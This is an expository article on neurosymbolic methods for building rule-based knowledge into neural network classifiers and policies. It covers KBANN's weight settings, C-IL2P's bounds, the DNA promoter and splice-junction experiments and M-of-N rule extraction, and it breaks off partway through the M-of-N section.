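# Encoding Symbolic Rules in the Structure of Neural Network Policies

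## Rules, decision trees, neural networks and policies

Encoding symbolic rules in a neural network means translating if-then statements, or a decision tree, into the network's units and weights. The network then follows the rules before it has seen any data, and training improves on them. Researchers have worked on this since about 1990, first for classifiers and later for policies, the functions an agent uses to choose its actions. An early classifier, KBANN, turned rules about DNA into a network. The work belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit, rule-like knowledge.

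*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes three ways to give a network symbolic knowledge. Loss constraining leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty during training whenever the network violates a logical formula. Embedding methods convert the knowledge into arrays of numbers for the network to train on. Structural constraining models all or part of the network on the steps for evaluating the formula. Rule encoding, as discussed here, is structural, so particular units and weights start out representing particular conditions and rules, and a person can inspect how they have changed after training. However, the rules that person reads may not be the ones the network now follows.

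### Policies and rewards

A policy is a function from states to actions. For example, a controller in a greenhouse might read the temperature and humidity every hour and either open or shut a motorised vent. The two readings make up the state, and opening and shutting the vent are the actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard notation, in which a deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a|s).

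After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The greenhouse's owner might give one point for each hour the plants stay healthy and subtract a penalty for lost heat. The agent aims to maximize its return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, observes the rewards and changes its policy to raise the expected return. It isn't told the correct action for each hour, whereas in supervised learning, which produced the earliest rule-based networks, every training example comes with the right answer.

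Policy-gradient methods compute how a small change in each policy parameter would alter the expected return, and move the parameters in the direction that raises it. Actor-critic methods add a second learned function, the critic, which estimates the expected return from a state or an action. The policy (the actor) can then learn from an average instead of the total from one lucky or unlucky run. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) gives data efficiency and stability as the reasons for adding the critic. Q-learning, another common method, learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate policy to adjust.

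### One controller written three ways

A gardener might write these instructions for the vent:

- If the temperature is above 28 °C, open it.
- If the temperature is above 10 °C and the humidity is above 80%, open it.
- Otherwise, shut it.

The first two are propositional rules. The "if" part of each contains one or more true-or-false conditions, called antecedents, which can be combined only with "and", "or" and "not". A rule such as "open the vent of any greenhouse that is hotter than the one next to it" is not propositional because it has variables that range over greenhouses. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) listed rules with variables among the things that nobody yet knew how to insert into a network.

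For short, call an hour "hot" above 28 °C, "warm" above 10 °C and "damp" above 80% humidity. (Every hot hour is then also a warm one.) As a decision tree, the same policy looks like this:

```
hot?
 ├─ yes: open
 └─ no:  warm?
          ├─ no:  shut
          └─ yes: damp?
                   ├─ yes: open
                   └─ no:  shut
```

A reader starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each answer and stops at a leaf, which holds the action.

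The third notation is disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands":

open = hot **or** (warm **and** damp)

Each alternative is a set of conditions, some possibly negated, that must all hold, and any one alternative is enough. To convert the tree to this form, one collects the paths that end in "open". There are two, "hot" and "not hot and warm and damp", and the "not hot" can be dropped because the first path already covers the hot hours. All three notations give the same action in every state. The tree is quicker for finding the action in a given hour, while the disjunctive form lists all the grounds for opening together.

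### The same controller as a network unit

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a bias and puts the result through a squashing function, which brings any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the logistic function, the usual choice in the early work, this is

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ.

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the bias. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) subtracts the bias. Many later papers add it, which only reverses the sign of θ. The output is near 1 when the weighted sum is well above the bias, and near 0 when it is well below.

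Let the inputs be hot, warm and damp, each 1 if true and 0 if false. Weights of 12, 6 and 6 with a bias of 9 then reproduce the gardener's policy:

| Conditions that hold | z | Output | Gardener's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −9 | 0.00 | shut |
| damp | −3 | 0.05 | shut |
| warm | −3 | 0.05 | shut |
| warm, damp | 3 | 0.95 | open |
| hot, warm | 9 | 1.00 | open |
| hot, warm, damp | 15 | 1.00 | open |

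With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit is a deterministic policy, but its output can also be used directly as the probability of opening the vent. A single unit cannot express every rule. For example, "open if exactly one of two conditions holds" needs a second layer, whose units take the first layer's outputs as inputs. With enough units, a network can express any propositional rule.

Translating a rule into a unit makes the output change smoothly with the weights, so a training algorithm can compute which way to move every weight at once. Discrete rules can't be adjusted this way, because an antecedent is either added or dropped whole. Shavlik concluded that searching the continuous space of weights works better on real problems than searching among discrete rules, but cautioned that the results behind this conclusion might be specific to the problems tested.

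Suppose the plants tolerate damp air better than the gardener thought and open vents waste heat, so training lowers the weight on "damp" from 6 to 2. In a warm, damp hour, z is now −1 and the output is 0.27, so the vent stays shut. This may well be an improvement, but the network no longer follows the second rule on the gardener's sheet.

### From rules to a network and back

Updating the written rules after training requires deriving rules from the trained network. Towell and Shavlik described the whole procedure in three steps, which are to insert rules into a network, refine the network by training, and extract the refined rules. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* turns these steps into a "neural-symbolic learning cycle", in which the extracted knowledge returns to the symbolic side for further use. According to *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), it can serve as prior knowledge for another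 round of learning when more data arrive.

If a person is to have a say, the cycle needs two more steps between extraction and the next round. In the greenhouse it would run as follows:

1. Insert: the gardener's rules become weights and a bias.
2. Train: rewards move the weights.
3. Extract: a procedure reads the new weights and returns "open if hot".
4. Check: the gardener compares this with what she knows, and remembers that mould grows on warm, damp nights, which the reward never measured.
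5. Correct: she restores the second rule, perhaps with a stricter limit of 90% humidity.
6. Reinsert: the corrected rules become weights again, and training can resume.

Few systems combine rule insertion, refinement and extraction. Shavlik pointed out that researchers can study the three steps separately, and many have. Each step can also fail in its own way. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) notes that a network is less likely to end up useful if its initial rules flatly contradict the data. Incomplete rules cause a subtler problem. In Shavlik's account, networks built from rules are good at discarding irrelevant rules but worse at making up for missing ones, because a short list of rules yields a network with too few units. Extraction usually reuses the units' original names, so if training has changed what a unit responds to, the extracted rule is mislabelled and misleads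 the reader. For example, a unit still named "damp" may no longer respond to dampness.

### Readable, editable, faithful

Three properties decide whether the checking and correcting can work.

A policy is readable if a person can follow it by hand from named inputs to the action. This is close to Lipton's (2016) notion of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which requires that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton separated the effort of working out one decision from the effort of taking in the whole model. A decision tree with thousands of leaves may need only a dozen tests for any one action, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore denied that rules and trees are inherently readable, since an unwieldy rule list can be harder to take in than a compact network.

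In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrote several types of policy as plain step-by-step programs and measured their readability by the time each took to choose an action and by the program's size. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. One of the programs, for a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the largest. The calculation is easy to follow, but a coefficient of −30.830 on the velocity does little to explain why the car should go left.

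How easily a person can understand a rule depends as much on its inputs as on its length. A short rule about the brightness of pixel 4,071 is useless to a reader, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, require states made of meaningful things, such as the objects in an image.

A policy is editable if changing a written rule changes the running policy in the stated way, without retraining. If the vent's controller executes the gardener's list directly, replacing 28 with 30 in the list makes the controller use 30. The same edit to a printout of rules extracted from a network has no effect on the vent. Researchers have written less about editability than about readability. Lipton's closest remark is that a useful explanation should let people contest its claims and modify the decision when a claim proves false.

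Fidelity is the share of inputs on which extracted rules give the same answer as the network they came from. It differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which the answer is right. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik derived decision trees from networks trained to diagnose heart disease. The networks were right on 84.5% of the test cases and the trees on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%.

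Rules can be readable without being faithful to the network, or the reverse. The gardener's old rules are easy to read, but if 15 of every 100 hours are warm and damp without being hot, they now match the trained unit in only 85. The 85% figure doesn't show that the rules disagree with the unit in every hour of that weather.

In the opposite case, a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and its output is high when at least 10 of them are true. Its exact translation into disjunctive normal form has 184,756 alternatives, one for every way of choosing 10 conditions from 20. The same problem occurs in milder form in real networks. One extraction method that Towell and Shavlik tested on a DNA problem produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents. These rules agreed with the network on only 87% of the training examples, and closer agreement would have required many more rules.

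### Models that are their own explanation

Rules can be the policy itself, in which case reading them shows how the policy makes decisions. They can also be an explanation produced afterwards for an opaque model, which continues to make the decisions. Saulières's survey counts 54 reinforcement learning works that make the policy itself understandable and 34 that fit a second, understandable model to an opaque one.

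Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against the second arrangement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. Rudin's more damaging point is that even close agreement between outputs shows little about how the model calculates them. For example, if a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race in the data, an explanation that predicts from race could match the model's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. High fidelity is therefore necessary for trusting extracted rules, but it does not show that the network reaches its answers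 in the same way.

A network with built-in rules moves between these two arrangements. Before training, its structure explains its decisions. After training, rules extracted from it are a post-hoc explanation while the network still makes the decisions. If the extracted rules replace the network, they become the policy and are judged on whether they perform as well as the network rather than on how faithfully they describe it.

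People want policies of the first sort mainly to find faults before they do harm. An agent can earn high rewards in training for the wrong reason, and Kohler and colleagues (2024) cite work in which heatmaps of the inputs that mattered to a decision misled people about this. Small policies are also easier to verify by machine. For a simulated moon lander, a solver can check whether any state close to the ground would make the policy thrust downwards. Kohler and colleagues (2025) found that the time for such queries on networks fell exponentially as the networks became simpler.

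Rudin argues that, contrary to a common objection, readable models need not perform worse when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. This evidence concerns prediction from tabular data and may not carry over to policies, which have to act well over many steps.

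The 2025 study is more relevant to policies, and its results depend on the task. It copied trained networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies. On the moon lander, making policies more readable did not reduce reward, up to a point. Pong even required a minimum level of readability, and a tree gave the best balance of reward and readability there. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state, none of the small policies reached the score that counts as solving the game. However, all of these policies imitated networks that were already trained. A policy that starts from a person's rules and then learns from its own rewards might lose less reward than a copy does, or it might lose its readability as it learns.

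## KBANN: propositional rules translated into network weights

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) builds a network from propositional rules and then trains it on labelled examples. Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe the full translation in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. McCulloch and Pitts had worked out in 1943 how to write logical rules as networks of units that switch abruptly between off and on. Towell and Shavlik added training, and used logistic units because abrupt ones provide no useful gradient for a training algorithm.

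In KBANN's rules, no conclusion may depend on itself. The rules usually form a hierarchy, in which some draw intermediate conclusions that others use. These intermediate conclusions become the network's hidden units. If there are none, the network has no hidden layer and can learn only what a single layer of units can express.

### From rules to units

The gardener's two vent rules, "open if hot" and "open if warm and damp", are enough to illustrate the seven steps of the translation.

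1. **Rewrite the rules.** When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each one that has more than one antecedent an intermediate conclusion of its own. "Open if warm and damp" becomes "muggy if warm and damp" and "open if muggy".
2. **Map them to a network.** Hot, warm and damp become input units, muggy becomes a hidden unit and open becomes the output unit. Each antecedent becomes a weighted link.
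3. **Number the levels.** A unit's level is the length of the longest path to it from an input, so muggy is at level 1 and open at level 2.
4. **Add hidden units.** This step is optional, and the user decides how many to add and at which levels.
5. **Add inputs** that the rules leave out but an expert thinks relevant, such as whether it is windy.
6. **Add links** of weight zero from every unit at one level to every unit at the next, wherever the rules have not already put a link.
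7. **Perturb the weights and biases** with small random numbers. These are too small to change the network's answers, but without them two added hidden units with the same links would receive the same corrections and remain copies of each other.

Step 1 prevents antecedents of different rules from jointly activating a unit when no rule applies. In Towell and Shavlik's example, one rule for a conclusion has the antecedents 1, 2 and 3, and another has 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed a single unit, the weights for each rule would have to sum to more than the bias, so all seven weights would sum to more than twice the bias. But the seven antecedents can also be split into 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3, 6, 7. Whatever the weights, at least one of these two mixtures must also exceed the bias and turn the unit on, although neither rule applies. A single unit could represent the gardener's policy only because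 one of the two rules has just one antecedent.

Steps 4 to 6 determine what training can add. The new wind input has a link to muggy, one level up, but none to open, two levels up. Suppose the vent should stay shut in a gale. Without an extra hidden unit, the wind can affect the vent only through muggy, so training has to change what that unit represents. Towell and Shavlik list this among KBANN's limitations, because training can add a missing rule only by altering an existing one until it represents both, which makes the network very hard to interpret. An extra hidden unit could represent the new rule separately, but the user has to guess in advance that a rule is missing. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, mentions a later algorithm by Opitz and Shavlik that decides during training where to add units.

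### Weights and biases

For a rule that joins its antecedents with "and", KBANN uses these settings:

- weight of each positive antecedent: ω
- weight of each negated antecedent: −ω
- bias: (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of positive antecedents

For an "or", every weight is ω and the bias is ω/2. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which worked well in their trials.

KBANN sets the bias of an "and" unit halfway between Pω, the weighted sum when the rule holds, and (P − 1)ω, the largest sum when it doesn't. It sets the bias of an "or" unit halfway between the sums for one true antecedent and for none. It also accepts rules of the form "at least N of these antecedents", for which the bias is (N − ½)ω.

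The rule "A if B, C, D and not E" has three positive antecedents, so with ω = 4 the bias is 10. If B, C and D are 1 and E is 0, then z = 12 − 10 = 2 and the output is 0.88. If one antecedent fails, for example because C is 0 or E is 1, then z is −2 and the output is 0.12. With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit follows the rule exactly.

In a hierarchy, however, most units take their inputs from other units, whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. If B, C and D are 0.88 and E is 0.12, then z = 4 × (3 × 0.88 − 0.12) − 10, or about 0.09, and the output is only 0.52. The next table follows a chain in which every rule has this form and each level takes its inputs from the level below.

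| Level | ω = 4, rule holds | ω = 4, one antecedent fails | ω = 8, rule holds | ω = 8, one antecedent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

With ω = 4, a conclusion that follows from the rules comes out as false at the third level. "Or" units can make a false conclusion come out as true. If a conclusion has five alternative rules and each falls one antecedent short, the five outputs of 0.12 together push the "or" unit to 0.59. Towell and Shavlik state that the initial network classifies as the rules do. This holds for shallow rule sets, but deep ones need a larger ω. Their paper gives an intuitive argument for the settings, assuming inputs close to 0 or 1, and refers to Towell's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), for the full proofs.

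### How large the weights must be

The Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming system (C-IL2P), which Garcez and Zaverucha published in 1999, gives an explicit lower bound on the weights. *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) restates the construction. C-IL2P's units output values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. A unit counts as true if its output is at least A_min, a chosen number between 0 and 1, and as false if its output is at most −A_min.

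Consider an "and" unit with k antecedents, each with weight W. If all of them are true, the weighted sum is at least k·A_min·W. If one is false, the sum is at most (k − 1)W − A_min·W, because the others may be as high as 1. C-IL2P puts the bias halfway between these two worst cases:

bias = (1 + A_min)(k − 1)W / 2

The weight must then be large enough for the output to clear A_min in the first case and to fall below −A_min in the second. Solving for W gives

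W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [m(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1]

where β is the steepness of the squashing function. The bound has to work for "or" units too, so m is the larger of two counts, the most antecedents in any rule and the most rules for any one conclusion. The denominator must be positive, so A_min must exceed (m − 1)/(m + 1).

Under these conditions, if a unit's inputs are all clearly true or clearly false, so is its output, and the guarantee holds through a chain of rules of any length. For m = 4 and β = 1, the smallest permitted W is about 3.9, reached when A_min is about 0.89. False and true are twice as far apart on C-IL2P's scale as on KBANN's, so this W corresponds to an ω of about 7.8, nearly double KBANN's usual value.

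C-IL2P also handles hierarchy differently. Each rule has one unit in a single hidden layer, and each output feeds back into the input of the same name, so a chain of rules takes several passes. França and colleagues give the example "A if B and C", "B if C and E and not D" and "D if E". Suppose C and E are true and the rest start as false. The first pass turns on B and D. The second turns on A, because B was on, and turns off B, because D was on. The third turns off A, and the network settles on C, D and E, which is the correct reading of the three rules. According to *Theory Refinement in Neural Networks*, a C-IL2P network computes the stable model of its rules, a standard definition of what follows from rules that contain "not".

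Another way to represent a rule is to replace a unit's weighted sum with a logical operation. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes units that compute "and" and "or" directly, using fuzzy logic, and notes that experts' knowledge can be built into such a network before training. Units of this kind date from the early 1990s, when Gupta and others defined them.

### Training away from the rules

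KBANN trains with backpropagation, which traces the output error back through the network and adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on that error. Networks built from rules are harder to train this way because their initial outputs are close to 0 or 1 even when they are wrong.

The usual error for an output a, when the correct answer is d, is ½(a − d)². Its slope with respect to the unit's z is

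(a − d) · a(1 − a)

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when a unit's output a is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1. An ordinary network starts with small random weights and outputs near 0.5, so the factor slows learning only slightly. But if a network built from rules outputs 0.02 where the correct answer is 1, the slope is only −0.98 × 0.0196, or about −0.019, so training corrects the most confident mistakes most slowly.

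Towell and Shavlik therefore used the cross-entropy error, a suggestion of Hinton's:

error = −[d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a)]

Apart from a constant, its slope is a − d. In the same example, the slope is −0.98, about fifty times as steep. In their experience, this shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

However, cross-entropy removes the factor only at the output units. An error signal that passes back through a hidden unit with output h is still multiplied by h(1 − h). When the unit's rule holds, this factor is about 0.10 for ω = 4 and 0.02 for ω = 8. A larger ω makes the initial network follow long chains of rules more exactly but also makes the rules harder to correct.

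If training can correct the rules, it can also wash them out. One remedy is to add a penalty to the error for every weight that moves away from its initial value:

penalty = λ · Σ (w − w_init)² / (1 + (w − w_init)²)

The constant λ sets how much staying close to the rules matters compared with fitting the examples. For small changes the penalty grows with the square of the change, but for any one weight it never exceeds λ. A weight that moves by 4 adds a penalty of 0.94λ, whereas sixteen weights that move by 1 each add 8λ in total. The formula therefore favours a few large corrections over many small ones, which makes the changes easier for a person to follow. Ordinary networks often use a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, but in a network built from rules this would slowly erase the rules.

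Towell and Shavlik left the penalty out of all the experiments in their 1994 paper, because its main benefit is a more interpretable network and they were measuring accuracy. Their results therefore describe networks in which training could overwrite the rules. In places they did use a stricter device, which lets the user mark a rule as "definitional". That rule's unit receives no extra links, and its weights stay fixed throughout training. This is KBANN's only firm guarantee that a rule will survive, and it covers only the marked rule. Training can still change how the rest of the network uses that rule's conclusion.

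### Promoters

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. In both, the input is a DNA sequence written in the letters A, G, C and T, and each position has four input units, one for each letter.

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase attaches. The data set contains 53 promoters and 53 other sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, each 57 letters long. Noordewier derived the rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a sequence is a promoter if it has a "contact" region and a suitable "conformation", or shape. Contact requires one pattern about 35 letters before the start of the gene and another about 10 letters before it. The two patterns and conformation each have four alternatives. One alternative for the first pattern is the sequence TTGACA, beginning 36 letters before the gene.

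None of the 106 sequences satisfies these rules, so as a classifier they reject every sequence and are right half the time. KBANN still did better with them than other methods did without them. *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the errors in a leave-one-out test, in which each sequence is classified by a system trained on the other 105.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
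|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 8 |
| O'Neill's hand-made filters | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
| ID3 (decision tree) | 19 |

In their 1994 comparison, Towell and Shavlik put the examples in eleven different orders and started from ten sets of initial weights, training 11,660 networks in all. They averaged the outputs of the ten networks and counted an example as an error only if most of the eleven trials got it wrong. This lowered every method's error count and more than halved Cobweb's. KBANN again misclassified the fewest sequences, but only four fewer than an ordinary network. Cost and Salzberg reported four errors for their method, PEBLS, which uses no rules, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that figure.

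The rules helped most when examples were scarce. KBANN's error rate on new promoter sequences was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with the largest set. KBANN needed around 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. Shavlik suggests thinking of a set of rules as equivalent to a certain number of examples, which makes rules most useful where examples are hard to obtain.

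KBANN also did better than systems that revise the rules without a network. EITHER, which adds and drops antecedents and rules, and Labyrinth-k, which starts a clustering method from the rules, both had error rates at least five percentage points higher than KBANN's. A third system, FOCL, could not use the promoter rules until its users had modified them, because the rules gave the same answer for every example. With 80 training examples, its error rate was then 14.2%, compared with 7.5% for KBANN.

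### Splice junctions

When a cell makes a protein, it cuts out some stretches of the genetic sequence and keeps the others. The borders between them are called splice junctions. The task is to decide whether the middle of a 60-letter sequence is a border from a kept stretch to a discarded one (E/I), from a discarded stretch to a kept one (I/E), or neither. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990) first applied KBANN to this task in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*. The data set has 3,190 examples, about half of them "neither" and a quarter in each of the other classes.

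The 23 initial rules classify 61% of the examples correctly, but again mostly by rejecting them. They find 40% of the I/E borders and only 3% of the E/I borders. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991) gives the error rates of seven methods on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, measured by tenfold cross-validation. The last column gives the average error rate, with the three classes weighted by their approximate shares of the data.

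| Method | Neither (%) | E/I (%) | I/E (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary network | 5.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| PEBLS | 6.9 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Perceptron (no hidden units) | 4.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| ID3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Cobweb | 11.8 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.1 | 11.7 | 9.1 | 20.7 |

KBANN had the lowest overall error, though it was not the best in any single class, and Towell and Shavlik call its lead over the ordinary network and PEBLS marginal. With few examples, KBANN was again about 20 points ahead of the ordinary network. But when they trained both on the largest available set, about 2,400 examples, KBANN was two points behind.

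They offer two explanations. The first is that the splice-junction rules are sparse and contain few intermediate conclusions, so they give the network little to build on. The second is that the rules may keep the network close to the solution they describe when the data support a different one. Nobody had a better set of splice-junction rules to test the first explanation. The second fits the learning curve and matters more for anyone who starts from rules, because it means that doing so can reduce accuracy once examples are plentiful.

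### Damaged rules

Towell and Shavlik tested how good the rules have to be by randomly damaging the promoter rules, training networks built from the damaged rules, and comparing the results with those of an ordinary network that had no rules.

- **Extra antecedents** did little harm. Even with one irrelevant antecedent for every two original ones, KBANN remained better than the ordinary network.
- **Missing antecedents** were worse. Shavlik puts the limit at about 25%, beyond which the rules did more harm than good.
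- **Inverted antecedents**, with "not" added or removed, did the most damage. Once 30% were wrong in this way, the ordinary network was better.
- **Missing rules** were tolerable up to about 10%.
- **Extra rules** had almost no effect.

The last result is only weak evidence about the effect of wrong rules that apply often, because most of the added rules probably never applied to any example. They had four random antecedents on average, and with four possible letters at each position, a rule with four antecedents matches only one sequence in 256.

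Towell and Shavlik conclude that it is better to include a doubtful rule than to leave it out, but better to say nothing than something absolutely false. This makes sense given the weight changes each error requires. Training can discard an irrelevant antecedent by reducing one weight, but to add a missing one it must find which of the hundreds of zero-weight links to strengthen. To correct an inverted antecedent, it must move a weight from −4 through zero to a positive value.

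### Where the accuracy came from

KBANN gives a network both a structure and a set of initial weights, and Towell and Shavlik tried to separate the effects of the two on the promoter problem. In one experiment, they kept the structure but replaced the weights with small random numbers. These networks learned more slowly and made more errors than KBANN's, and were no better than ordinary networks, so the pattern of links alone was not enough to produce KBANN's advantage.

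Towell and Shavlik then tested whether connecting the hidden units to the right inputs was enough. They took ordinary networks whose hidden units were linked only to the positions that the rules mention, and added the missing links a few at a time. The best of these networks, with 15% of the missing links added, did better than fully connected ones but significantly worse than KBANN. They conclude that structure and weights work together, since only the combination supplies ready-made intermediate conclusions such as "contact".

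Other researchers doubted that the promoter problem needed a network at all. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, deleted the conformation rules and relaxed the remaining patterns, so that a sequence could miss some of the letters and still match. No training was involved:

| Letters that may be missing from each pattern | Accuracy on the 106 sequences |
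|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.9% |

The biologists' patterns were thus largely right, and the rules failed only because they required a perfect match. In KBANN, allowing two missing letters means lowering the bias of each pattern unit by 2ω and leaving the weights unchanged. Ortega chose the number two by looking at all 106 sequences, so 93.4% is not a fair test result. But when he had a program choose the number from 85 training examples and tested it on the other 21, it averaged 92.5%. KBANN had the same accuracy with 80 examples (a 7.5% error rate), but it had several thousand weights to adjust, while Ortega's program had only one number.

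Donoho and Rendell reach a similar conclusion in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*. They think KBANN's strength may come from replacing rules that match or fail with units that can accept a partial match, and that a simpler representation might do as well. They cite NEITHER-MofN, a system that revises rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions" and reached comparable accuracy on promoters in much less time. Unlike a network, it cannot weight conditions differently, but it apparently did not need to on this problem. They also note that KBANN keeps the basic structure of the initial rules, because training changes the network in small steps and is unlikely to reorganise it.

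The promoter rules may also have suited KBANN unusually well. They wrongly reject promoters but never wrongly accept other sequences. *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* (Koppel, Feldman and Segre, 1994) calls this pattern atypical of flawed rules and describes the rule set as trivial because it is so shallow. Towell and Shavlik concede that KBANN works best on rules that are too specific, and that both of their DNA problems have such rules. They add that neither they nor Noordewier knew this when he compiled the rules, so they did not choose the rules to favor KBANN.

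### From classifiers to policies

These experiments used networks with about two dozen hidden units and, for promoters, a data set of 106 sequences. Mooney and Shavlik themselves now review the rule-refinement work of the 1990s as historical context for newer methods. KBANN's advantage when training examples are few is the result most likely to carry over. It appeared on both DNA problems and, according to Shavlik, on two others.

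KBANN is also a classifier, so a wrong answer for one DNA sequence has no effect on the next, whereas a policy's mistakes change the states that follow. Shavlik mentions an early step towards policies, in which he, Scott and Ray used the same approach to initialise a controller for a simple chemical plant, with equations in place of logical rules. A later system, RATLE, gave rules to an agent during reinforcement learning.

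Rules are easy to put into KBANN but hard to check after training. The first limitation Towell and Shavlik list is that people cannot understand what a trained network has learned, which also makes it hard to convince experts that its conclusions are reliable. For example, the promoter network started with rules about conformation, but Ortega reports that none of the rules learned in the early KBANN experiments referred to it, and a biologist consulted about another system agreed that the condition should be dropped. Training had apparently made a sensible correction, but finding it required a separate procedure for extracting rules from the weights.

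## M-of-N extraction: reading the refined rules back out

A trained KBANN network for promoters holds its refined rules in about 3,000 weighted links. Towell and Shavlik's MofN method turns such a network back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". It derives rules for one unit at a time, and the rules together form a hierarchy like the one KBANN started from.

### Searching for sufficient sets of inputs

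If every input to a unit is either 0 or 1, each link contributes its whole weight or nothing. The unit is on when these contributions add up to more than the bias. Extraction searches for rules, which are sets of input values that guarantee the unit is on whatever the remaining inputs are.

The gardener's vent unit has weights of 12 for hot, 6 for warm and 6 for damp, and a bias of 9. Hot is the only input that exceeds the bias by itself. Warm and damp exceed it together, with a sum of 12. The pairs that include hot also exceed it, but "open if hot" already covers them, so the search drops them and returns the gardener's two rules. Once training has lowered the weight on damp to 2, warm and damp sum to only 8, and the search returns only "open if hot".

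An input with a negative weight can only help turn the unit off, so it can appear in a rule only with "not". Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of 9. The first two inputs add up to 10, but the fifth could reduce the sum to 6. A rule that uses the first two must therefore also require either the third input or the absence of the fifth.

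Algorithms that search for these sets directly are called subset methods. A complete search is exact, but a unit with n links has 2ⁿ subsets. That is 8 for the vent, about a million for a unit with 20 links, and far too many for any computer to search in the promoter network, which has 228 input units. Searching from the network's inputs straight to its outputs is even harder, because an input acting through a hidden layer can raise or lower an output. A rule may therefore require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which makes 3ⁿ possible rules for n inputs.

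Practical versions limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. For comparison with MofN, Towell and Shavlik wrote SUBSET, which instead limits the number of rules per unit. It finds some sets of positive links whose combined weight exceeds the bias, and for each one it finds the sets of negative links that would cancel it. The resulting rule requires the positive set and forbids every cancelling set.

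SUBSET's output was repetitive, which suggested a better format. For one unit, it returned four rules for A, with the antecedents "B, C, D", "B, C, not E", "B, D, not E" and "C, D, not E". Together, these are equivalent to the single rule "A if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

### The six steps of MofN

An M-of-N rule is an ordinary "and" when M equals N and an ordinary "or" when M is 1. For values of M in between, it can be far shorter than the equivalent list of rules. The unit described earlier that needs 10 of its 20 inputs takes one line in this format instead of 184,756. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), which revived the format for much larger networks, points out that it suits them because an M-of-N rule is itself a simple unit whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose threshold is M.

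MofN assumes that links with similar weights are interchangeable. Towell and Shavlik illustrate the procedure in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a unit Z that has seven links, A to G, and a bias of 10.9.

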